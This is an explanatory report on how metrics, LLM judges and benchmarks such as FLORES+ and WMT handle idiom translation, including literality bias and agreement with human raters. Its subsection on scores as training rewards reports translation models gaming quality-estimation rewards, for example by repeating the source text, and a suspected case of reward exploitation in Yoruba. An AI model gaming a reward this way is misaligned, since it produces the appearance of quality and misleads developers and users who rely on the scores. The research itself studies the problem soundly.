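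An LLM judge scores translations by following written instructions. One prompt in GEMBA, a widely used set, uses a scale from 0, for "no meaning preserved", to 100, for "perfect meaning and grammar", with no mention of idioms. In their work on when to look up an idiom, Li and colleagues also used a more specific five-point scale, which gives 1 point to a translation that conveys only the literal meaning and 5 to one that conveys the figurative meaning in natural, idiomatic wording. These instructions focus the judge on the idiom, but the judge can apply them correctly only if it can interpret the idiom.

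### How word overlap punishes a paraphrase

The sentence "He will finally pay you back when pigs fly" shows the problem with word overlap. Suppose the only reference is the French version with the equivalent idiom, *Il te remboursera enfin quand les poules auront des dents*. The table gives scores out of 100 for three other versions, calculated with the standard formulas and ignoring punctuation.

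| French version | Meaning | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Il te remboursera enfin quand les cochons voleront* | Literal, but a reader may guess it | 53 | 63 |
| *Il te remboursera enfin* | The opposite: he will pay | 22 | 44 |
| *Il ne te remboursera jamais* | Correct: he will never pay | 0 | 29 |

BLEU calculates what share of the translation's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference. For the literal version, these shares are 6 of 8, 5 of 7, 4 of 6 and 3 of 5, and their geometric mean is 0.68. BLEU then multiplies this by a penalty for being shorter than the reference, here 0.78, which gives 0.53. The paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the reference, which makes the geometric mean zero and therefore the score zero. In the version that leaves out the idiom, every word and sequence counted also occurs in the reference, so it loses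 points only for being short.

BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of text, where chance differences in wording partly cancel out. Many programs adjust the formula to avoid zero scores for single sentences. More references would also help. If *Il ne te remboursera jamais* were a second reference, the paraphrase would get a perfect score.

The same thing happens with real output. *Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives the sentence "As the example of Cyprus shows, Ankara does not pull its punches." The reference uses a French idiom about not using the back of the spoon. The system's translation, which says that Ankara does not pull the strings, is wrong but identical to the reference up to and including the word "Ankara". The paper introduced LitTER, a measure designed to detect literal translations of idioms, but also shows cases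 in which LitTER fails.

### Literal and idiomatic translations side by side

The most direct test of literality bias comes from Marmonier and colleagues, whose October 2026 dataset is the source of the sentence about pigs. It has 163 English sentences, each with a literal and an idiomatic translation into one of nine languages: 38 in Spanish, 20 in French, and 15 each in Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Turkish. The researchers and their native-speaking colleagues chose idioms that have a ready equivalent in the target language but with different literal wording.

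One sentence is "I tried reading the instructions, but it's all Greek to me." In the idiomatic Greek translation, the speaker says the instructions look Chinese. In the literal one, the speaker says they are all Greek, which a Greek reader could take to mean that they are easy to read.

Marmonier and colleagues randomly joined the base sentences into 1,200 passages for each language, each two to five sentences long. They then scored the literal and idiomatic versions without reference translations, using eleven quality-estimation metrics (five from the COMET family and six from the MetricX family) and ten open language models as judges.

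The researchers compared the scores using a preference ratio, the average score of the literal translations divided by the average score of the idiomatic ones. A ratio above 1 means that the literal translations scored better, which is a literality bias. MetricX counts errors, so a lower score is better, and the researchers inverted its ratio to keep the interpretation the same.

For English to Greek, CometKiwi, a COMET metric from 2022, scored the literal translations about 45% higher on average than the idiomatic ones (a ratio of 1.449). Gemma-4-31B, a Google language model from 2026, gave the literal translations less than half the average score of the idiomatic ones (a ratio of 0.493).

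The table shows the ratios for eight of the systems in five languages. The language models were in their reasoning modes.

| System | Greek | Arabic | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi, 2022 | 1.449 | 1.230 | 1.221 | 1.093 | 1.065 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.125 | 0.896 | 0.971 | 0.778 | 0.675 |
| MetricX-23-QE, XXL | 1.316 | 1.033 | 1.403 | 1.206 | 0.877 |
| MetricX-24, XXL | 0.509 | 0.635 | 0.759 | 0.496 | 0.374 |
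| OLMo-3-32B | 1.603 | 1.319 | 1.072 | 0.985 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.180 | 1.038 | 0.916 | 0.898 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.238 | 1.295 | 0.853 | 0.810 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.465 | 0.407 | 0.281 |

Only Gemma-4-31B and the two larger versions of MetricX-24 had ratios below 1 in all nine languages. Whether a ratio is above or below 1 is more informative than how far it is from 1, because the systems use their scales differently. A metric that gives almost every translation a score between 0.7 and 0.9 cannot produce a ratio as extreme as one from a judge that uses the whole range from 0 to 100.

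Larger versions of a system usually had less bias. Marmonier and colleagues suggest this is because a scoring program must have memorised an idiom to recognise a good equivalent, and larger models can memorise more. This matches the finding that translation models fail mostly because they cannot recall an idiom's meaning.

Training also matters. The largest versions of MetricX-23 and MetricX-24 both have 13 billion parameters, yet the Greek ratio fell from 1.316 to 0.509 between them. OLMo-3-32B, which was trained on far fewer languages, did worse than Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. Greater size did not always help. The 2023 CometKiwi XL is about six times as large as the 2022 version, but its Greek ratio was 2.338.

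The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had ratios very close to 1 in every language. These ratios are not evidence of fairness, because the model gave the two kinds of translation nearly the same scores and evidently could not distinguish them. Reasoning before scoring did not reliably reduce literality bias. It lowered the Greek ratio from 0.578 to 0.493 for Gemma-4-31B but raised it from 2.117 to 3.238 for the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B.

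### Partly literal passages

Real translations usually mix literal and idiomatic sentences. For a finer test, the researchers took 300 three-sentence passages per language and made four versions of each, with zero, one, two or three sentences translated literally. A good score should fall with each additional literal sentence.

They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four versions form six pairs. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a fully reversed one gives −1. If a judge swaps only the two middle versions, five pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Random scores give an average tau of about 0.

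In Greek, the 2022 CometKiwi averaged −0.796, close to a complete reversal. The two best systems, MetricX-24 XXL and Gemma-4-31B, averaged 0.629 and 0.715. Gemma's lead was much wider in Arabic (0.950 against 0.355) and French (0.947 against 0.387), and its average was above 0.9 in seven of the nine languages. MetricX-24 can therefore usually tell a fully literal passage from a fully idiomatic one, but it is much less reliable when a passage mixes the two, as most machine translations probably do.

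The test measures how many sentences in a passage are translated literally. It does not show how a system scores a single idiom translated half literally, for instance with the right meaning but a strange image.

### How far these results reach

All the source sentences are in English, and all nine target languages have plenty of digital text. Greek has the least, and the bias was usually worst in Greek. This suggests the bias may be stronger in low-resource languages, but one language is weak evidence. Scores may also be less reliable for rarer idioms or those from other source languages.

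The 1,200 passages per language contain much less information than 1,200 independent passages would. In the seven languages with 15 base sentences, each sentence appears about 280 times across the passages. Fifteen sentences can form at most 225 different pairs, even counting order and repeats, so some of the 300 two-sentence passages must be duplicates. If a metric scores two or three of the base sentences wrongly, the error affects the whole result for that language. A significance test that treated the passages as independent would understate the uncertainty.

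Some of the "literal" translations are also good. The source sentence "He ran as fast as he could" is hardly an idiom, and its "literal" French version, *Il a couru aussi vite qu'il le pouvait*, is normal French. A judge is right to give it full marks, but the ratio counts this towards literality bias. Nobody outside the project checked the translations, and the researchers did not measure how far the people who made them agreed. They used only one style of prompt, which did not mention idioms, and tested no closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

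These weaknesses affect the exact ratios more than the main finding. The 2022 CometKiwi shows a literality bias in all nine languages, which is unlikely to come from a few odd sentences. Marmonier and colleagues warn that a company relying on such scores could rank a skilled human translation below a poor, literal machine translation, so people should stay involved in decisions about translations and about translators' work.

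### Agreement with human raters

A score can favour idiomatic translations in such a test and still be poor at ranking the translations that systems actually produce. Tian, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Literal Mapping* with MENT, a dataset published in January 2026. It contains 753 difficult sentences in Chinese or English, taken from social media, poetry, literature, and a cross-cultural set with many idioms and culture-specific items. Ten systems, including NLLB-200, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated each sentence into the other language, and people scored all 7,530 translations.

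The raters all had degrees in translation and experience judging translations. They scored each translation as a whole from 0 to 4 rather than marking individual errors, because a misunderstood piece of slang can distort a whole sentence. One Chinese post uses a small symbol for the messaging service QQ. A translation that named the service got 4 from all three raters, while one that left the symbol unexplained got 2.

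At least two people scored the ten translations of each sentence. If the correlation between any two raters' scores was below 0.7, the researchers sent the set back for new scores. They did this for 22.2% of the sets, and discarded the 4.7% of these on which the raters still disagreed. The remaining scores are therefore fairly consistent, but the process may have removed some of the hardest cases, on which qualified people can reasonably differ.

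The combined figure below averages twelve measures of how well each automatic score agrees with human scores, six for the ranking of the ten systems and six for individual translations. The last two columns show the rank correlation for individual translations, where 1 would mean that the automatic score put them in the same order as the raters.

| Score | Combined, out of 100 | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
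|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 64.9 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| COMET | 69.0 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| MetricX-24 with a reference | 56.2 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| CometKiwi | 42.8 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| MetricX-24 without a reference | 41.7 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o with the GEMBA 0–100 prompt | 77.2 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| RATE | 80.4 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Quality estimation, which scores a translation without a reference, did worst. MetricX-24 agreed with human judgements much better when it had a reference, presumably because the reference supplied the meaning, as a gloss does for a translating model. In the cross-cultural group, which is the closest to idioms, COMET with a reference scored 72.8, almost as high as the GPT-4o judge at 75.0, while the best quality-estimation metric scored 52.4. For Chinese idioms, Yang and colleagues found that the automatic scores they tested had correlations below 0.48 with human judgement.

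MetricX-24 gave seemingly conflicting results on two different tasks. In the test by Marmonier and colleagues, the XL version had a ratio of 0.654 for Chinese, a clear advantage for idiomatic translations. On MENT, the same version's scores agreed poorly with human judgements when it had no reference. Marmonier and colleagues compared an established idiom with a word-for-word rendering, while the MENT raters compared ten attempts at slang, poetry or metaphor, many of them wrong in different ways. A metric that does well on the first task may therefore be unreliable on the second.

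The prompt made a large difference. GPT-4o scored 77.2 when asked for a number from 0 to 100, but 47.4 with EAPrompt, which has the model list the errors and then count them. A result for "GPT-4o as a judge" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

The reference translations may also have affected the results. Gemini 3 Pro drafted most of them. Human annotators chose the best of five drafts for each sentence and edited 29% of the final references. Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the ten systems tested, so any similarity in wording between the two models may have raised its BLEU and COMET scores. MENT covers only Chinese and English, and a language model helped select the sentences for difficulty.

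### Letting the judge search and compare

Tian and colleagues built RATE to correct two weaknesses of LLM judges, which may lack information about recent slang or an obscure allusion and may give similar translations different scores. A controlling model chooses each step and can call three other models. One scores the translation and gives a confidence level, one searches the web, and one compares the translation with others of the same sentence. The controller can repeat these steps up to ten times.

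In one example, a Chinese sentence contained slang based on words that sound alike. RATE searched for the slang's meaning and gave a word-for-word translation 0 out of 4. It reused the search results for the next translation, which conveyed the pun's meaning, and gave it 4. A third translation, "How ridiculous!", captured the general sense but not the nuance, and the scoring model was uncertain. The comparison model ranked it above a poor translation that had scored 1, and the final score was 2. The comparison model is given each pair twice, with the positions swapped, to keep the order from affecting the result.

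Without search, the combined figure fell from 80.4 to 77.6, and without comparison it fell to 79.0. Without either, it was 76.8, slightly below the simple GPT-4o judge. Search helped more from Chinese to English, where removing it caused a 5.1-point drop, probably because Chinese poems and posts contain allusions that the judge had to look up. From English to Chinese, the drop was only 0.5 points, and RATE did no better overall than the simple judge.

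The extra work may not be worthwhile on ordinary text. On a standard set of English-to-German translations, RATE ranked whole systems very well, but its correlation with human scores for individual translations was 0.39, compared with 0.63 for the quality-estimation version of MetricX-23. A metric that works well on general text can fail on slang and idioms, and vice versa.

### Scores as training rewards

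Developers also use automatic scores as rewards when they train translation models by reinforcement learning, as Li and colleagues did for idiom lookups. If the scores come from quality estimation, the training needs no reference translations, which is attractive for languages that have few. But the model learns whatever raises the score, whether or not readers would consider it an improvement.

Using automatic scores as rewards can harm translation models. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examines how quality-estimation metrics score faulty attempts to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. Expressed as a reward, the MetricX score runs from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. MetricX gave −2.36 to a translation into Korean, −3.08 to a rewording in English, and −2.05 to a Chinese version with an invented clause. When the researchers used such scores as rewards,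 models translating in some directions learned to repeat the source text.

One solution, WALAR, gives the lowest possible reward to output in the wrong language and adds a reward for covering the source words. A program matches words in the source to words of similar meaning in the translation, and the reward falls when words on either side have no match. With WALAR, the average score Gemini 3 Flash gave to one 8-billion-parameter model's translations rose from 57 to 67 out of 100 across more than 1,400 language directions.

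The word-matching reward could favour literal translations of idioms. If "when pigs fly" is translated as *quand les poules auront des dents* ("when hens have teeth"), neither the hens nor the teeth match anything in the English. A literal translation would probably score higher on this part of the reward, because its word for pigs matches "pigs" and *voleront* matches "fly". This risk is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test idioms.

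Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained two versions of NLLB-200 to translate from English into 13 languages. Half of the reward came from CometKiwi and half from LaBSE, which measures how close two sentences are in meaning. Average overlap with reference translations rose in every language, but people often could not see the difference. They preferred the trained model's output 68% of the time and the original's 8% for Traditional Chinese, but showed no clear preference for Turkish, Bengali and Polish.

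Training sometimes went wrong. In Tibetan, a longer training run made the model's output almost useless unless the researchers stopped it early. In Yoruba, the larger model's overlap score rose slightly while its COMET score fell, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to exploit the reward. They did not test idioms either. But CometKiwi's 2022 version scored literal translations higher in all nine languages that Marmonier and colleagues studied, so training a model to raise that score could plausibly make its translations more literal.

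Google's TranslateGemma is a more reassuring case. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), its training combined five rewards:

- MetricX-24 XXL, used without a reference
- a second quality-estimation model that marks individual errors
- chrF, which compares the output with machine-made reference translations
- a language model that penalises wording a native speaker would not use
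- a general reward for abilities such as reasoning and following instructions

The first of these is one of the few metrics that scored idiomatic translations higher in all nine languages, and the naturalness reward should also discourage odd literal phrases. chrF could penalize an idiomatic translation that differs from the reference. Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter model with Gemma 3, the model it came from, in ten language directions. They found that the new model made fewer or less serious errors in seven, including English to Swahili and English to Marathi. The models were about even in the two directions into German, and the new model did worse from Japanese to English, mainly because it mistranslated more names. The test texts included literature and social media, but the report has no separate results for idioms.

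There is also evidence that such rewards can help. *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats* reports that idiom translation improved by 14 points after training with quality-estimation rewards on Chinese and Hindi idioms. If models always picked up a reward's bias toward literal translation, this training should have made idiom translation worse. The result may depend on the metric and on the training sentences, which all contained idioms.

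Automatic scores overstate a system's gains when developers use the same metric to improve the system and to evaluate it, because the system learns to exploit flaws that the metric cannot detect. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this "metric interference". Switching to a different metric helps only if it does not share those flaws. If both metrics score literal translations higher, both scores could rise while the model's translations of idioms get worse.

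Some developers now split the reward into parts. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward in which an LLM judge scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately. This makes cultural fit an explicit aim, but the judge must still recognise the idiom. None of these projects compared a biased reward with an unbiased one and had people judge the resulting idiom translations, so it is plausible but not yet shown that biased rewards harm idiom translation.

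### Scores for low-resource languages

Learned metrics are trained on human ratings, most of which cover well-resourced languages. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a project on translating science into African languages, notes that the standard version of COMET was trained mainly on ratings for European languages and does worse on African ones. Researchers have responded by building versions for African languages.

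The first, AfriCOMET, appeared in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023). The team collected human ratings for 13 African languages, with simplified instructions because the usual error-marking scheme was too complex. To build the metric, they took a language model adapted to African languages and trained it on ratings from well-resourced languages. Its rank correlation with human judgements was 0.441, which was the best available at the time but too low to rely on the metric for any single translation.

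*SSA-COMET* (2025) introduced a successor metric, trained on human ratings covering 14 African language pairs, and compared it with LLM judges. *AfriScience-MT* uses it as its main measure and describes it as the strongest learned metric for sub-Saharan African languages, rivalling much larger LLM judges.

General metrics can be less reliable for these languages even on ordinary sentences. Before training their models, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues checked whether the rewards could rank six translations of decreasing quality for each of 50 sentences per language. In Yoruba, the absolute correlation with the true order was 0.94 for LaBSE but 0.81 for CometKiwi. This was easier than ranking real translations because the researchers had constructed the differences in quality.

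The shortage extends beyond Africa. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) built the first dataset for sentence-level quality estimation from English into Malayalam, a language of southern India. It trained models to score translations, identify types of error and describe translation quality in words. A description, unlike a score, could show a human checker whether the model had noticed an idiom. However, the descriptions used for training were machine-made, so they could pass on another model's misunderstanding.

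The African versions of COMET should be better than the standard version at judging general translations into the languages they cover. It is unknown whether they also score a good Yoruba or Swahili equivalent of an English idiom above a literal translation, because no published test seems to have compared the two in any African language.

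## Why do general translation benchmarks miss the problem?

General benchmarks probably contain few idioms, and most of those are English. They also average scores over all their sentences, so a system could mistranslate half the idioms in a test and lose less than half a point out of 100. The best-known annual tests became harder in 2025 and 2026, but they still have no separate score for idioms. An idiom test can reveal failures that a general test misses, though it adds little when the systems being compared differ greatly in overall quality.

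### What the standard tests contain

Much of the published evidence on translation between many languages comes from four tests. The figures for the first three come from Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, which describes Meta's translation system for more than 1,600 languages.

| Test | Source of the sentences | Coverage | Kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | English news, children's books and travel guides | 213 language varieties | 3 |
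| BOUQuET | New paragraphs in eight languages other than English | 275 language varieties | 8 |
| Bible test | The Gospel of John | 1,561 language varieties | 1 |
| WMT26 | Documents in English, Czech and Chinese | 23 translation directions | 4 |

FLORES+ grew out of a 2019 test for Nepali and Sinhala. For a 2022 version, professional translators put 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage into 101 languages, and reviewers checked the results. Meta then doubled the number of languages. Every language has the same sentences, so researchers can test a system on any pair of languages. But the sentences are factual prose, which probably contains fewer idioms than conversation or fiction.

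Meta created BOUQuET to avoid some of these limits. Linguists wrote paragraphs in Egyptian Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, and added English translations, notes on context and formality labels. Translators could then work from a language they knew well. Alastruey and colleagues report that translation companies working only from English charged more and delivered worse translations.

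The Bible test uses the Gospel of John because the Gospels are the most widely translated books of the Bible and John differs most from the other three. Even so, about 30% of John's verses closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible. Models have also probably seen the whole Bible in training, so a good score may come partly from memory.

### An audit of FLORES+

In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) checked the FLORES+ translations in Japanese, Asante Twi from Ghana, South Azerbaijani from Iran, and Jinghpaw from northern Myanmar. One native speaker of each language compared 50 English sentences with their translations and marked any errors as minor, major or critical. The researchers limited the check to 50 sentences because the technical content made the work slow.

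Their quality score gives a sentence 3 points if it is correct, 2 if its errors are minor, 1 if they are major and 0 if they are critical. The total is a percentage of the maximum.

| Language | Correct sentences, out of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% |

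The FLORES team claimed scores above 90% but did not explain its formula, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. The auditors' formula is also harsh, since a text with one minor error in every sentence would score only 67%. In South Azerbaijani, the most common fault was spelling, often a missing invisible character that keeps two letters apart, and writers of the language vary in how they use it. A second formula, which weighs errors against word count, gave Asante Twi 94% and the other three languages between 71% and 86%.

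The Jinghpaw translations look poor on either formula. The annotator found mistranslations in 22 sentences and missing information in 20. However, one annotator's judgements do not show how far another speaker would agree, and 50 sentences in each of four languages are weak evidence about the other 200 or so languages. Taguchi and colleagues mention an earlier project that found enough problems in four African languages to propose corrections, so the faults probably extend beyond their sample.

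The annotators also found that the sentences assume knowledge of life in English-speaking countries. Jinghpaw has no native word for spring, because its speakers live in a region without four seasons. It also has no widely accepted term for a pit stop in motor racing or a goal in football. Even the Japanese annotator did not know the term "co-driver". FLORES+ therefore contains culture-specific items, but they test whether a language has words for English-speaking culture.

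One of the critical errors is a mistranslated figurative phrase. In the English sentence, a politician named Hsieh argues that "the photogenic Ma was more style than substance". The Japanese reference translation says that Ma looks better in photographs than in real life. A system that translated the phrase correctly would match this reference less closely and could get a lower score as a result.

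The audit also tested whether a system could earn points just by copying names from the English. The researchers added 50 dummy words to each answer so that BLEU would not penalise it for being short. The copied names still scored an average of only 0.29 BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment shows little about how much names inflate the scores of real translations.

An experiment on translation from Jinghpaw into English gives a better reason for concern. The researchers further trained a version of Meta's NLLB model on folktales and histories told by Jinghpaw speakers, dictionary examples and filtered web data. The table shows the model's BLEU scores.

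| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 13.95 | 4.87 |
| Folktales and histories | 2.29 | 13.40 |
| Dialogues from a language textbook | 16.66 | 22.44 |

A developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have rejected the model that was better at stories and conversation. Some of the improvement on stories is unsurprising because the training and test stories came from the same collection, but the dialogues came from a different source.

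### Whose idioms a translated test contains

Every FLORES+ sentence was first written in English, so any idioms the translators faced were English ones. Researchers can also test translation from Yoruba into English, but the Yoruba text is itself a translation, so it contains a Yoruba idiom only if the translator chose one. "Fish or crab?", the Yoruba way of asking whether something is positive or negative, would be an odd choice in a news report that reviewers will compare with the English. A system could therefore do well from Yoruba into English without knowing any Yoruba idioms.

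BOUQuET partly solves this problem, because its writers worked in eight languages and could use the idioms of each. Its text in the more than 260 other languages is still a translation.

The Bible is full of figurative language, but its images come from the ancient Near East. The Gospel of John calls Jesus the Lamb of God, and Franco Aixelá cited the biblical lamb as an image that is hard to translate into Inuit languages. Testing a system against an Inuit version of John can show whether it reproduces the translators' solution, but not whether it can translate expressions that Inuit speakers use among themselves.

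### How an average hides idioms

Even when a test contains idioms, they have little effect on the overall score. The fall in the average equals the share of sentences with an idiom, times the share of those that are mistranslated, times the points lost for each mistranslation. If 3% of sentences contain an idiom, half of those are mistranslated, and each mistranslation loses 25 points out of 100, the average falls by 0.03 × 0.5 × 25, or 0.375 points. These figures and the others in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

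| Sentences with an idiom | Idioms that fail | Points lost per failure | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 25 | 0.375 |
| 3% | 25% | 25 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 50% | 25 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |

The first two rows show that halving the failure rate would raise the score by less than 0.2 points. Chance could easily hide a gain of that size. If the scores of individual sentences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 1,000 sentences has a standard error of 20/√1,000, or about 0.63 points. Detecting even the full loss of 0.375 points would require a standard error of about 0.19 points, which means testing more than 11,000 sentences. Comparing two systems on the same sentences reduces the noise, but the gain would still be easy to miss. In a test of 100 sentences that all contain idioms, the loss is 12.5 points and the standard error is 2 points.

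The calculation also assumes that the score falls when an idiom fails. If an automatic metric prefers literal translations, the average could even rise.

The scores for individual sentences can still reveal the problem. Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*, searched the English sentences in WMT tests from 2017 to 2024 for idioms containing a verb, such as "take the lion's share". They compared the human scores for each year's four best systems. Sentences with these idioms tended to score lower than sentences without such expressions, while human translations suffered less.

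GPT-4o selected the idiom sentences, and it was right about 80% of the time on sentences with known labels. Its mistakes probably made the difference look smaller than it was. The organisers of general tests could label idioms more carefully and publish a separate score for them without collecting new translations.

### Harder tests at WMT

WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where researchers submit systems to a shared test. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...". They chose more complex texts and developed a way to select difficult ones. The test covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems, made up of 36 entries and 24 language models or online services that the organisers added. For half the pairs, professional annotators judged translations of whole documents from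 four or five kinds of text.

The 2026 WMT test was harder still for most languages. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) had people mark errors in one strong system's translations of the 2024 and 2026 tests. (Kocmi helps organise WMT and works for Cohere, which makes North Small Translate.) Across nine languages, the share of passages with at least one major error rose from 15.8% to 24.0%. For Mexican Spanish it rose from 14.2% to 34.9%, but for Korean it fell from 29.9% to 19.3%. Some of the annotators differed between the two years, so the changes for single languages are uncertain.

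A harder test does not necessarily contain more idioms, and some methods of selecting difficult texts could even remove them. When preparing its training data, Cohere had a language model check draft translations and discarded the texts that the model rated as easy. If the model accepts a literal translation of an idiom, this method discards the sentence as easy.

Cohere's experience shows why a general score is not enough. Early human evaluation found that its model had trouble with idioms, tone and formality. In response, the developers added 512,000 machine-translated sentences based on English idiom collections to the training data. Their main results include separate scores for terminology, long documents and structured text such as web pages, but not for idioms, so they do not show how well the added sentences worked.

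The 2026 test has some advantages for studying idioms. WMT (2026) planned to include social media conversations and spoken dialogue, where people probably use more idioms than in news. It also planned to have people evaluate nearly every system by comparing translations of the same text, which might make an odd literal phrase easier to notice. The new languages included three small ones, Ladin and Ligurian from Italy and Northern Sámi from the far north of Europe. Ladin and Ligurian language institutes helped support the test translations and human evaluation.

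But all three appear only as target languages. Of the 23 directions, 19 start from English, three from Czech and one from Chinese, and none translates into English. The test can show how systems translate an English idiom into Ladin, but not whether they can interpret a Ladin one.

The references may also carry over machine errors. According to WMT, any references for 2026 would be machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected and reviewed. An editor in a hurry might keep a literal translation if it reads smoothly.

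Since 2018, WMT has also let researchers add test suites, which are sets of sentences designed to examine a particular difficulty. For example, *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading systems on 465 handmade items covering 55 linguistic phenomena. In 2026, WMT also accepted suites for translation directions outside the main test, so a team could have submitted one on Yoruba or Ladin idioms, but no suite devoted to figurative language seems to have appeared that year.

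### Coverage has grown faster than cultural testing

*Omnilingual MT*, published in March 2026, shows how far language coverage has outpaced cultural testing. Alastruey and colleagues report that their models understand more than 400 languages "sufficiently well", up from about 200 for earlier systems. They also report "non-trivial" performance when translating from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200.

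The three multilingual tests together cover 1,714 language varieties. FLORES+ and BOUQuET cover at most 488 of them, even if they have no languages in common, so for at least 1,226 the only test is verses from the Gospel of John. By comparison, the MIDI idiom dataset covers 18 languages and dialects, and the WISDOM proverb collection covers 30.

The Bible test is still useful as a first check. Alastruey and colleagues found that many older models could interpret a little-supported language but not write it, and their output bore almost no resemblance to the right text. A system that cannot write a recognisable sentence in a language is not ready for an idiom test. But the claim that a system supports 1,600 languages is not evidence that it can translate what people say to one another in most of them.

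### Are idioms a fair test?

Idioms can matter even if few sentences contain one, because a document has many sentences. If 3% of sentences contain an idiom, as in the earlier illustration, a 40-sentence document has about a 70% chance of containing at least one. If half of all idioms are mistranslated, it has about a 45% chance of containing a mistranslated one. Both figures assume that idioms are spread at random. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a single critical failure may destroy a user's trust.

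Figurative language also comes up often in their collection of difficult examples. A language model labelled what made each of the 3,456 examples difficult. Metaphor was the most common specific label, with 1,082 examples, followed by cultural knowledge with 986. People found these examples by looking for failures, so the counts don't represent ordinary text. In one Greek example, a power cut has made a team miss a deadline, and the speaker adds "go cry, Charalambos", an idiom for a disaster. Google Translate treated part of the phrase as a name, and Gemma 4 wrote "Cry me a river", which wrongly mocks the people affected.

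Idioms do partly test memory. In MIDI, giving models the idiom's meaning removed most of the gap between high- and low-resource languages, so the test largely measured what models had learned. This matters because a translator who has never learned a Yoruba idiom will often get it wrong. A test can require more than memory by also using the same phrases literally, as MIDI does. A greater danger is that developers may train on a published list of idioms, and the score would then show only that the model has seen the list.

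Sentences with idioms may also be harder to translate for other reasons, so Liu and colleagues had a language model replace each idiom with plain words, turning "spill the beans" into "reveal the secret". For verbal idioms, every system's average error score improved in every language tested. Google Translate's score into German fell from 1.92 to 1.47 on MetricX's 25-point error scale. Replacing phrases such as "give a speech", whose meaning is fairly clear from the words, changed the score by only 0.01. In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues conclude that the expression itself causes most of the loss in quality.

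The most serious objection is that an idiom score may only repeat what a general score already shows. The same study partly supports this. From English into German, its eight systems rank in the same order on sentences with verbal idioms as on sentences with phrases like "give a speech", which are close to ordinary prose. Into Russian and Czech, only one pair of neighbouring systems changes places. The order changes more for Chinese, where SeamlessM4T is fifth on idioms and last on the plainer sentences. All the scores come from an automatic metric. The systems range from small older models to Google Translate, and when systems differ this much, the better one usually does better on idioms too.

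General scores are less informative about strong systems. Each example from Zouhar and colleagues comes with rules for a correct translation, such as that the Greek phrase must convey a disaster. Gemma 4 checked translations of 911 examples against these rules and separately gave each translation a general quality score.

| Translator | Examples that passed every rule | General score, out of 100 |
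|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 99.1% | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 83.1 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus have almost the same general score, but Gemini passed about three times as many examples. The human translations have a 99.1% pass rate, which is expected because they had to pass the rules to enter the collection, but three models have higher general scores. When 22 people rated a sample of translations, their ranking of the systems agreed much more closely with the ranking from the rules (a Kendall's tau of 0.91) than with the ranking from general scores given by language models (0.35).

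These examples cover many difficulties besides idioms, so they support tests of specific difficulties in general, rather than idiom tests in particular. The closest evidence on idioms alone is the Croatian study, in which GPT-4o translated idioms in context less accurately than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. No study seems to have tested a range of current systems on both general translation and idioms, with people judging both, and measured how closely the two rankings agree.

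## Who counts as an expert, and how far do experts agree?

Judging a translated idiom takes knowledge of two languages, skill in translation and sometimes specialist knowledge of proverbs or customs. Few people have all of these. Professional translators judge differently from students and crowd workers (people paid small sums for short online tasks), and seem more willing to accept wording that departs from the source. Even native speakers agree only moderately about idioms and puns. Some of the disagreement comes from haste, and some from real differences in how people use their language.

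### Four kinds of knowledge

The Chinese saying "speak of Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives" shows what each kind of knowledge contributes.

| Kind of knowledge | What it tells a judge |
|---|---|
| Native command of the source language or dialect | People say this when someone they were just talking about walks in |
| Native command of the target language | English speakers say "speak of the devil" in the same situation |
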